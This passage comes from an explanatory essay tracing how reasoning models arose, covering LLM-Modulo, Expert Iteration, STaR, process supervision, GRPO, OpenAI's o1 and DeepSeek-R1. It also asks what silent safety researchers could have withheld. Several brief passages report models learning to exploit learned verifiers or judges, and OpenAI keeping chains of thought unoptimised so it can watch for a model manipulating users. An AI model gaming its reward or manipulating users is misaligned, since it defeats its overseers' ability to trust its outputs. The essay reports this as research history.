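The critics disagreed about the remedy. Subbarao Kambhampati, who led the Arizona group, wanted to keep language models as a source of ideas and stop relying on them to check their own work. His group had tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, the task of colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. GPT-4 was poor at producing valid colourings and no better at recognising them. Letting it criticise and revise its own attempts made the results worse, because it sometimes found a correct colouring by luck and then changed it.

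Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed what they called an LLM-Modulo framework, in which a language model makes guesses and outside checkers test them.

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. The model, or a program, translates the plan into the format that each checker needs.
3. Checkers such as VAL look for errors. Other checkers, which can themselves be language models, judge style and preferences.
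4. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt. The feedback may be as brief as "try again" or may list every error.
5. The model proposes another plan, and the process repeats until the checkers for correctness accept one or the attempts run out.

With VAL as the checker, this raised success within 15 rounds to 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics. On Mystery Blocksworld, success reached only about 10%. The checker can reject bad plans, but the model still has to propose a good one. Even 82% is lower than one might expect. A model with an independent 34% chance on each attempt would almost always succeed at least once in 15, so some problems evidently stayed out of reach however often the model guessed.

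The group acknowledged that a conventional planner is far more efficient on problems it can handle. They expected the framework to be useful for messier tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget, where it raised the success rate about sixfold. They also suggested that plans approved by a reliable checker would make better training data than plans the model had checked itself, an idea close to RLVR.

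Noam Brown, who had built poker-playing programs, also hoped to make language models think before responding. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he recalled joining OpenAI with the idea that ChatGPT did not really do this, while game-playing programs improved greatly when they had time to think. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably worse than top human players if it had to move instantly. But its method, Monte Carlo tree search, does not work for poker, and Brown wanted something general enough for language. He gave this account after o1 came out, so it is weaker evidence of what he thought beforehand than a slide from the time would be.

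Brown thinks longer thought helps most with problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to recognise, such as Sudoku puzzles. Kambhampati's group doubted that language models would benefit from this ease of checking, because checking is not necessarily easier than solving for a model that retrieves something resembling an answer instead of working it out. Whichever view is right, a model can improve with an outside checker, but otherwise it has to find its own mistakes while answering, which GPT-4 could not do in the colouring experiment.

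LeCun wanted to replace the architecture. In his design, a world model predicts the outcome of each imagined series of actions, a cost module scores the outcomes, and the system picks the series with the lowest cost. It plans at several levels of detail. To travel from an office at New York University to Paris, it would first plan to reach the airport, then plan the steps for getting there, such as going down to the street and taking a taxi. LeCun advised his Harvard audience to abandon generative models, which include language models, and to abandon reinforcement learning except to correct the system when its plans did not produce the predicted outcome. Within six months, OpenAI released o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning.

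### What a silent researcher could still have hidden

The diagnosis that language models could not plan was already public in 2023, so a safety researcher who declined to repeat it kept nothing from developers. For the diagnosis alone, Δ in the inequality was close to zero. The critics were less independent than a list of their names suggests. LeCun's slide on planning cites *PlanBench*, and Kambhampati's group thanked LeCun for discussions. But this matters little here, because developers needed to hear the diagnosis only once.

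A tested remedy would have been much more valuable. A developer who took all the critics seriously would have had to choose among Bengio's recombining modules, LeCun's world models, Kambhampati's outside checkers and Brown's longer thinking, with no proof that any of them would lead to general reasoning. Anyone who had privately got a language model to correct its own mistakes, even in a small experiment, could have told developers which of these directions to fund. Conjecture had this sort of information in mind when it classed its interest in a published technique as secret.

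A researcher could also have withheld the details that make a method work. Brown said that OpenAI's leadership was convinced something in this direction had to succeed, but that the path was never clear and much of the earlier research did not work. He said that proposing that a model think for longer is easy, but making it happen is much harder. Or a researcher may have been silent about a different ingredient, such as a way to learn continuously from experience, which would not have helped anyone build o1.

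## 2017 to 2024: The published methods behind reasoning models

By February 2024, researchers had published most of the methods a developer needs to train a reasoning model. They had shown how to make a language model write out its steps, how to check its answers, and how to train it on its own successful attempts at a tolerable cost. OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, so the best guide to which of these methods mattered is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with an account of its training.

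### Search as a teacher

The oldest idea in the recipe comes from board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) starts from the distinction between fast and slow thought that Bengio used in his keynote more than two years later. Intuition corresponds to a neural network that picks a move immediately, and deliberation to a tree search that plays out many possible continuations and tracks which ones lead to wins. The paper's method, Expert Iteration, uses the network and the search to improve each other.

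1. The network, called the apprentice, plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. The tree search, called the expert, examines each position at length and chooses a move.
3. Training makes the apprentice imitate these choices, so that it finds at a glance what the search found slowly.
4. The improved apprentice steers the next round of searching towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger, and the cycle starts again.

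They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Guiding the search with a trained network helped much more than searching longer. The guided search beat plain search in 97% of games, while doubling the number of simulations in plain search won only 56% of games against the undoubled version. The program started with only the rules of Hex. After training, it won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move.

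David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind had independently developed the same loop for Go. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed the original AlphaGo without studying any human games. It used roughly 100,000 times as much training computation as the Hex program. The Hex paper first came out after DeepMind had submitted its paper but before that paper appeared in October 2017. If either group had kept quiet, the other would have published the central idea within months.

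A program of this kind can use computation during training and while searching in a game. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how well one can replace the other. Andy Jones, an independent researcher in London, trained about 200 Hex networks and then varied how much they searched. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation let him cut the search by a factor of about 15 without weakening the program. Conversely, a developer could match the effect of ten times the training by searching about 15 times as much. Jones was surprised that the exchange was so easy. He reasoned that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. The training took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards, so a determined hobbyist could have discovered the same thing.

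### Written steps and checked answers

A program can search Hex mechanically because the game has a short list of legal moves and a clear winner. A word problem has no such list of legal next sentences. Before anyone could apply Expert Iteration to language, they needed counterparts to the moves and to winning.

For language models, the counterpart to moves in a game was intermediate text. In late 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained language models to write their intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". To add two long numbers, for example, the model writes out each column and the digit it carries. Models with scratchpads got perfect scores on sums of the lengths they had practised and also did well on longer ones, while models trained to give the answer directly did neither. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that, without further training, a few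 worked examples in the prompt were enough to make a large model write a chain of thought and answer more accurately.

Christiano recalled that users of GPT-3 had found this out for themselves in 2020. The writer Gwern Branwen's online bibliography *'inner monologue (AI)'* lists a 2026 article whose title credits gamers on the message board 4chan with inventing AI reasoning by accident.

In math problems, the counterpart to winning a game was getting the correct answer. In October 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of primary-school math word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They also trained a model, called a verifier, to estimate how likely a solution is to be correct. Another model writes many solutions to a problem, and the verifier picks the one it rates highest.

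Even a simple vote among a model's answers improves accuracy considerably. *RL for LLMs*, Brown's slides for a Stanford course, gives the example of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics. Its score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when it produced many solutions and submitted the most common answer. Models could evidently solve more problems than their first attempts showed. But the benefit of voting levelled off before 100 samples, and a vote, unlike a good verifier, can never select a correct answer that the model reaches only rarely.

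### How STaR trained a model on its own reasoning

Choosing among many answers doesn't change the model, so the next question takes just as many attempts. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", instead trained the model on its successful attempts. The Stanford and Google researchers acknowledged Expert Iteration as an inspiration. Their method needed a large set of questions with known answers, but only about ten examples of written-out reasoning.

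1. Show the model the examples and have it write a chain of thought and an answer for every question in the set.
2. Keep each chain that ends in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, reveal the correct answer as a hint and have the model write a chain that leads to it. Keep the successful ones, but delete the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept.
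5. Use the new model to repeat the process until its score stops rising.

Step 3 includes hints because a model that learns only from its successes gets no information from the questions it fails. Without hints, the model stops improving once it can't solve any new questions.

Zelikman and colleagues started with GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 36.6% when prompted to reason and 60.0% after ordinary training on the answers alone. With STaR, it scored 72.5%, almost equal to the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and had trained on the answers. Its scores on GSM8K were much lower, at 10.7% with STaR and 5.8% after training on the answers alone.

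STaR also didn't help GPT-2, even on arithmetic, because that older and smaller model reasoned too badly to begin with. Lucky guesses were another problem. A model that guesses on a five-way multiple-choice question is right a fifth of the time, and STaR then trains it on the reasoning that came before the guess, however bad. Some of the chains that passed the filter only restated the question and asserted the answer. Sampling more varied attempts made this worse, because it produced more right answers with wrong reasoning.

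STaR is close to reinforcement learning, and Zelikman and colleagues spelled out the connection. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard formula for improving the expected reward adjusts the model in the direction

reward × ∇ log p(chain of thought and answer | question)

where ∇ log p is the change in parameters that would make that text more probable. Failed attempts are multiplied by zero and drop out, which is exactly what step 2 does. Zelikman and colleagues encouraged others to explore the link further. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought was therefore in the open literature, with its mathematics and an experiment, thirteen months before Byrnes wrote that he was withholding ideas about what language models lack.

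### Grading each step

One remedy for lucky guesses is to judge the reasoning as well as the answer. Researchers call this process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which is based only on the answer. In November 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two on GSM8K and found that they led to about the same number of correct answers, but that with process supervision fewer of those answers came from bad reasoning.

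In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labour. People read solutions to MATH problems and marked each step as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. Most of the solutions they saw were wrong ones that the verifier had scored highly, because labels on these improved it the most. OpenAI released the resulting data set, which has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

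A verifier trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies the estimates to score the whole solution. Three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of 0.16, so one bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. When this verifier chose among many solutions by a model based on GPT-4, it picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On a separate set of recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 solutions per question to choose from, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained only on outcomes and 61.3% for majority voting.

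The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so these figures alone don't prove that grading steps is better. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, using their best large verifier in place of human markers, and process supervision still did clearly better. To reconcile this with DeepMind's result, they pointed out that a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision in their own data.

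However, they did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. They called doing so "a natural next step" and deliberately left it out of the study. OpenAI thus told its competitors in May 2023 what the next step in the research was, without showing its results.

In the same month, Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind published *Tree of Thoughts*, a method that brought back explicit search. A language model proposes several possible next steps and rates them, while an ordinary program keeps track of the tree and returns to an earlier branch when one fails. The program, which is outside the model, supplied the backtracking that critics said was missing. DeepSeek-R1 backtracks in its chain of thought, without such a program.

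Human labels were expensive, and in December 2023 Peiyi Wang and colleagues published *Math-Shepherd*, a method that does without them. It has a model complete the solution several times from each step and grades the step by how often the completions reach the right answer. In August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, Charlie Snell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and Google DeepMind found that the best way to use inference compute on a language model depends on how hard the question is. On questions that a small model could sometimes solve, extra inference compute could work better than using a much larger model. Jones's trade-off between training and thinking time therefore held for language too, but only on those questions.

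### How GRPO works

DeepSeek-R1 was trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that first appeared in a paper about a much smaller model, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). GRPO is a modified version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. PPO compares the reward for each answer with an expected reward, which it estimates by training a second network. This network is usually about as large as the language model, so it takes up a great deal of memory. GRPO removes the second network. It has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average reward as the expected reward.

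1. Sample a group of answers to one question from the current model.
2. Give each answer a reward, r.
3. Work out each answer's advantage: A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
4. Make every token more probable in answers with a positive advantage, and less probable in answers with a negative one. A limit prevents any single update from changing a token's probability too much, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting far from a reference copy.
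5. Sample new answers from the updated model and repeat.

Suppose the model answers a question four times, and a checker gives the answers rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the first and last answers more likely and the middle two less likely. STaR would have trained only on the two successes.

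If only the first answer is correct, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. In general, when a share s of the group is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − s)/s). A single correct answer in a group of 64 has an advantage of almost +8, so a rare success on a hard question changes the model far more than another success on an easy one.

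If all four answers fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, and the model learns nothing from them. The standard deviation is also 0, so the version of GRPO in *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The model also learns nothing if all four answers are correct. The training in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves out any question that does not have at least one right and one wrong answer in its group.

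A larger group is less likely to contain only wrong answers. If the model has probability p of solving a question on any one attempt, at least one of G answers is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ. When p is 1%, this is about 4% for a group of four, 15% for a group of 16 and 47% for a group of 64. When p is zero, a larger group doesn't help. STaR failed with GPT-2 for much the same reason.

GRPO also gives the same advantage to every token in an answer, so training can make bad steps more likely when they appear in a correct solution and good steps less likely when they appear in a failed one. These errors partly average out over many samples, because good steps appear more often in correct solutions. Shao and colleagues also described a version that rewards each step separately.

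DeepSeekMath used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each. The model's score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K. It also improved on tests that were not part of the reinforcement learning, including a set of Chinese school problems.

A reader at the time could easily have thought reinforcement learning was a minor final step. DeepSeek's starting model scored 12.5% on MATH. Further training on mathematical web pages raised the score to 36.2%, and training on worked solutions raised it to 46.8%. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then added five points. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, which left little room to try an approach, abandon it and try another. The algorithm was public seven months before o1, but nobody had published evidence that it could produce a model that reasons at length.

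### From a learned reward to a checker

In the worked example, a checker assigns the 0s and 1s, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeekMath* instead took its rewards from a verifier that Shao and colleagues had trained by the *Math-Shepherd* method, so the known answers influenced the model only indirectly.

A model trained with a learned verifier instead of an answer key can learn to write bad answers that the verifier happens to overrate, because it produces thousands of answers during training and becomes more likely to write whatever scores well. Shao and colleagues experimented with retraining the verifier as the model changed, since an old verifier might no longer be good enough to supervise it. RLVR avoids most of this problem because its checker follows fixed rules. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same point about process supervision,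 whose learned graders bring back the opportunities for cheating that RLVR had removed from grading final answers.

An automatic check accepts a right answer even when the reasoning behind it is wrong, and it works only on questions whose answers a program can check.

Checkable rewards for language models also predate 2024. In February 2022 Stanislas Polu and colleagues at OpenAI applied a form of Expert Iteration to proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Their system used a language model to search for proofs, kept those that Lean accepted and trained the model on them. But it worked only on problems that someone had translated into Lean, and it started from a model already trained on a large amount of mathematics. The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" came later, in a report by the Allen Institute for AI in November 2024.

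### What researchers with safety motives published

Some of this work came from people who worried about the dangers of AI but published it anyway. Conjecture's 2022 policy would have kept all of it secret at first. Because the work is public, readers can trace how developers used it.

Learning from human preferences is the most influential case. In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described how to train a system towards a goal that nobody can write as a formula. People compare pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to score well on that model. The researchers were concerned that AI systems would otherwise pursue badly specified goals. Two years later Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, including Christiano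 and Amodei, applied the method to language models, and it eventually became the standard way to turn a base model into a chatbot.

Much of the method in *DeepSeekMath* comes from this work on learning from human preferences. The model samples answers, a reward model scores them, an algorithm from the PPO family adjusts the parameters, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy. GRPO adjusts the parameters with less computation. The method was developed to train models on human preferences, but DeepSeek did not use preferences to teach reasoning. It first trained a version of R1 called R1-Zero with rewards from fixed rules, and used preferences only later, to make the finished model helpful and harmless. Byrnes had a point in 2023 when he called reinforcement learning from human feedback a finishing step, but it had given developers years of practice at running reinforcement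 learning on large language models.

Process supervision had a more explicit safety argument behind it. In April 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit research laboratory, published an essay urging developers to supervise process rather than outcomes. Lightman and colleagues, who included Leike, also argued that rewarding a model for steps people approve of should lead it to reason in ways people can follow, while rewarding only results may teach it to exploit flaws in the reward. Safer methods often make a model less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues claimed that process supervision had a negative alignment tax because it also produced better answers, and they hoped this would persuade developers to adopt it. Leake later treated usefulness to both safety and capabilities as a reason to keep quiet.

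Developers adopted process supervision for a while. *Math-Shepherd* automated it, and the first GRPO experiments used a verifier trained that way. DeepSeek then abandoned it, and R1-Zero learned to reason from rewards for the final answer and the format, with nobody grading the steps. Hunter Lightman went on to work on o1, but how much process supervision contributed to that model is unknown outside OpenAI. The 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held back for testing became a standard benchmark, MATH-500, and DeepSeek reported R1's score on it.

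The safety benefit lasted only as long as developers kept rewarding good reasoning steps. Once rewarding outcomes gave better results for less effort, the negative tax no longer gave them a reason to do so. Developers therefore trained reasoning models in the way Lightman and colleagues had warned about, while the team's data and methods remained available to anyone who wanted a more capable verifier.

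Jones's connection to AI safety is looser. His funding came from Survival and Flourishing, which supports work on the long-term survival of civilisation. Jared Kaplan, who soon afterwards co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested the experiment on trading training for search, and Jones thanked Leike and Christiano for advice. But Jones said he did the research because large experiments had become too expensive for most people, and he wanted to use cheap ones to predict their results. He released his code, models and data. A developer could learn from his work that giving a model more time to think was promising, but not how to make a language model think, and R1's training uses no tree search.

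Preference learning probably contributed most to reasoning models, through the tools and experience it gave developers. Other central methods, including chain-of-thought prompting, STaR and GRPO, came from papers that presented them as ways to make models more capable or cheaper to train. Those papers would still have been published if safety researchers had agreed to stay silent about missing ingredients.

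The table gives the first public version of each component, which was often months before formal publication.

| Component | First public statement | Authors' affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Training a network to imitate its own search | May 2017, Anthony and colleagues | University College London, Alan Turing Institute |
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017, Christiano and colleagues | OpenAI, DeepMind |
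| PPO | July 2017, Schulman and colleagues | OpenAI |
| The same search-and-imitate loop at large scale, in AlphaGo Zero | October 2017, Silver and colleagues | DeepMind |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2020, informally, by GPT-3 users; January 2022, Wei and colleagues | None for the users; Google |
| Measured exchange of training compute for inference compute | April 2021, Jones | Independent |
| Verifiers for word problems | October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues | OpenAI |
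| Scratchpads | Late 2021, Nye and colleagues | Google, MIT |
| Expert Iteration on machine-checked proofs | February 2022, Polu and colleagues | OpenAI |
| STaR | March 2022, Zelikman and colleagues | Stanford, Google |
| Process supervision | April 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun; large-scale test May 2023, Lightman and colleagues | Ought; OpenAI |
| Tree of Thoughts | May 2023, Yao and colleagues | Princeton, Google DeepMind |
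| Automatic grading of steps | December 2023, Wang and colleagues | Peking University, DeepSeek and others |
| GRPO | February 2024, Shao and colleagues | DeepSeek, Tsinghua University, Peking University |
| Matching inference compute to difficulty | August 2024, Snell and colleagues | UC Berkeley, Google DeepMind |

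## September 2024 to 2025: OpenAI's o1 and its reproduction by other laboratories

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of the first reasoning model, and a smaller version, o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. The company did not identify the algorithm, describe the problems used in training or disclose how much computing power it took.

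### The results OpenAI published

The announcement includes two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, an exam that helps select the US mathematical olympiad team. Accuracy rises with the amount of reinforcement learning in one chart, and with the time the model spends thinking in the other. The compute axes are logarithmic, so the relationship is roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b log(compute)

and each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. This cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy stops at 100%. A commenter on Jesse Hoogland's *o1 a technical primer* (2024) also suspected that the two charts cover very different amounts of compute. A company can spend tens of millions of dollars on training a model, but not on answering each question.

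OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its main general-purpose model at the time. The figures below show the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on its first attempt. For Codeforces, a programming contest site, they instead show the percentage of human competitors the model outperformed.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
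| Codeforces | 11 | 62 | 89 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics only | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology only | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

The gains were largest in mathematics, programming and physics, which require many steps of reasoning. They were small in biology and general knowledge, which probably depend more on recall. When people compared answers to open-ended requests, they strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for coding, mathematics and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. OpenAI generally ran o1 at its highest inference compute setting, so the table doesn't separate the effect of better training from that of longer thinking.

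Generating many answers still helped. On AIME, o1's score rose to 83% when it took a vote among 64 answers, and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. OpenAI also entered a version trained further on programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With the 50 submissions per problem that human contestants get, it scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

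### How the developers say they got there

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Hunter Lightman said that his team had built several special-purpose systems for mathematics, and that a model trained with what became the o1 method outscored all of them. When the researchers read its chains of thought, they found that it would get stuck, write something like "Wait, this is wrong", and look for another approach.

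Noam Brown said that the team had spent a long time discussing how to get a model to backtrack and recognise its mistakes. They eventually decided to try letting it think for longer, as a baseline for cleverer ideas. Backtracking and self-correction then appeared without anyone having designed them. If this account is right, the abilities that critics had called missing came from a simple method that OpenAI had expected to improve on.

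Brown also explained why others had neglected the approach. Deep reinforcement learning was fashionable from about 2015 to 2019, but after GPT-3 succeeded without it, many researchers lost faith in it or moved to other subjects. This matches what Byrnes wrote in 2023 about the field's low opinion of reinforcement learning. The third interviewee, Ilge Akkaya, had joined OpenAI five and a half years earlier to work on robotics, which she then thought was the way to AGI. She admitted she had been wrong about the route several times.

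These are recollections from employees promoting a new product, and the interviewer acknowledged that they could not reveal everything. Jerry Tworek, a research lead at OpenAI, was a little more specific in *OpenAI releases o1, its first model with ‘reasoning’ abilities* (2024). He mentioned "a completely new optimization algorithm" and a data set made for the purpose, but nobody outside the company can tell how new the algorithm was.

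### What OpenAI hid

Besides the recipe, OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary written by the model. One reason it gave was safety. It wanted to read the chains for signs that the model was manipulating users, and thought this would work only if it did not train the chains to look acceptable. Without that training, the chains might contain things the company did not want users to see. OpenAI also listed competitive advantage as a reason, and Brown told Sequoia Capital that hiding the chains was no more contentious inside OpenAI than keeping a leading model's parameters private.

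The chains were valuable to competitors because a smaller model can be trained on them directly, which is called distillation. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text generated by DeepSeek's own model, R1. One with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, more than Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. For a 32-billion-parameter model, distillation from R1 also worked better than applying reinforcement learning to the model directly. If OpenAI had displayed o1's chains in full, its competitors could have tried distillation in September 2024.

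OpenAI did not keep the project itself secret. On the day of release, Willison (2024) recalled in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that people had already been talking about a model codenamed "strawberry". OpenAI staff worried about a leak when they saw people online joking that language models could not count the letters in "strawberry", though Brown said this was a coincidence. The announcement also included several long chains of thought from o1-preview. In one, the model tries to decipher a code and abandons one idea after another, starting many of its lines with "Alternatively". This example showed readers the behaviour that a competing model would have to learn.

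### The systems that followed

Other developers had comparable models within months, but they differed greatly in how much they revealed about them.

| Date | System | Developer | What the developer disclosed about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | No recipe |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3 | Allen Institute for AI | Data, code and full recipe |
| November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | Model parameters, but no recipe |
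| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | No recipe |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Model parameters and method, but not the training problems |
| January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | Method, but not the model parameters |

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) was an open attempt to match the way companies turn a base model into an assistant, not to build a reasoning model. It trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on example answers and human-style preferences, then added RLVR as a final stage. A later edition of the report added a model with 405 billion parameters, and RLVR raised that model's score on MATH from 59.9% to 67.3%. A commenter on Hoogland's primer said that Nathan Lambert had run RLVR for longer and found that the model began to write o1-like remarks about checking its own work.

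Google did not explain how it had trained Flash Thinking. In January 2025, a commenter on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) could not tell from Google's announcements whether the model had learned to reason through its own reinforcement learning or by distillation from a larger, unreleased model. Alibaba said similarly little about how it had trained QwQ-32B-Preview, but it credited reinforcement learning when it released the finished QwQ-32B in March 2025.

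Moonshot's paper on Kimi k1.5 came out in the same week as DeepSeek's paper on R1. Both companies used reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, without tree search, process reward models (networks that grade each step of the reasoning) or PPO's value network. Neither could have copied the other's paper, so they had either reached the same simple design independently or heard similar things about what worked.

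### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the best public test of how much a language model can learn from reinforcement learning alone. Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. They skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates worked answers. In a short instruction, they asked the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. They did not ask it to reflect, check its work or use any particular strategy, because they wanted to see what it would develop by itself.

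They then trained it with GRPO and two kinds of reward.

1. **Accuracy.** For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against a set of tests.
2. **Format.** The model got a reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

The training did not reward the content of the reasoning. The researchers chose not to use a neural network as a judge because they had found that a model could learn to exploit one during long training, and because retraining the judge would have required more computing power and complicated the process.

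In the first version of the paper, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over thousands of training steps. The revised version, which *Nature* published in September 2025, gives the final score as 77.9%. R1-Zero reached 86.7% with a vote among 64 answers, compared with 83.3% for o1 under the same procedure. It remained well behind o1 on Codeforces. The AIME figures are averages over many samples, but the year's two exams have only 30 questions in total, so a difference of three percentage points amounts to about one question.

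During training, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the training did not reward length. The model also began to revisit earlier steps and try other approaches. The paper's best-known example comes from a partly trained version solving an equation with nested square roots. Partway through, its output contains the phrases "Wait, wait" and "aha moment", then starts again from the original equation. Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed than the researchers. In *On DeepSeek’s r1* (2025), he argued that people use these strategies throughout the text that the base model learned from, so training would naturally reinforce them when they led to correct answers.

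The claim that R1-Zero learned without human solutions applies only to its reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the base model had been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, and on some web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models. They said they had not included these answers deliberately. The answers could have helped DeepSeek somewhat, if indirectly, but they would not have contained o1's raw chains of thought, which users could not see.

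R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the finished R1 in stages. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it again on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary writing, and finished with reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests. After fine-tuning on the readable examples, the model scored only 59.0% on the AIME mathematics test. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, barely more than R1-Zero. The later stages helped much more with programming contests and open-ended requests. On ArenaHard, which tests open-ended requests, R1's win rate was 92.3%, compared with R1-Zero's 53.6%.

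DeepSeek also reported what had failed. Mowshowitz noted approvingly that the team had tried both process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search without success. Tree search was probably difficult because a board game offers at most a few hundred moves at a time, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of which are not meaningful steps in an argument. These were one team's failures, and Mowshowitz linked to the researcher Lifan Yuan, who argued that the problems with process rewards could be fixed. But they show that DeepSeek did not need the explicit search that many critics had expected a planning system to use.

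### What o1's release gave away

DeepSeek did not work independently of o1. In DeepSeek's paper, Guo and colleagues credited OpenAI with being the first to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought, measured their own results against o1's, and wrote that no earlier published approach had matched o1.

OpenAI's secrecy about o1 seems to have held up well until the model's release, and a safety researcher concluded in an online discussion that it had worked surprisingly well, despite press reports and rumours about the project. According to a source the researcher considered credible, OpenAI had kept the improvements behind o1 to itself for some time. Its employees believed that other leading companies had already discovered something similar, when those companies were far behind. The release therefore helped competitors much more than OpenAI had expected.

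Another participant asked what competitors could have learned from the release beyond what they knew from the rumours, given that OpenAI never explained its method. The researcher replied that the few details that emerged helped a great deal, mostly because people could now use the model. The researcher added that competitors had not been motivated to copy the work before the release because they did not know how important it was or how good the results were.

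The dates fit this explanation. Rumours about Q* had circulated since late 2023 without any competitor releasing a reasoning model, yet DeepSeek showed its preview about ten weeks after o1-preview. However, release dates show only when companies chose to launch. A commenter on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* quoted the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel as saying in early 2025 that Anthropic allegedly had an unreleased reasoning model better than o3, o1's successor. If companies held back finished models, some may have been closer behind OpenAI than the source believed. DeepSeek had also been applying reinforcement learning to mathematics since before February 2024, so it had earlier work to build on when o1-preview came out in September. The claim about OpenAI's employees is second-hand, and nobody has documented it publicly.

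Hoogland argued that OpenAI had disclosed enough to "tightly constrain the space of possibilities". OpenAI had announced that the method used reinforcement learning and a chain of thought, and its staff had said that nobody programmed in the backtracking. Following a talk by the computer scientists Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter, Hoogland described four ways to combine these ingredients with a learned or automatic verifier.

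1. Train the model to imitate its own successful attempts, much as STaR did. Rush called this "Guess and Check".
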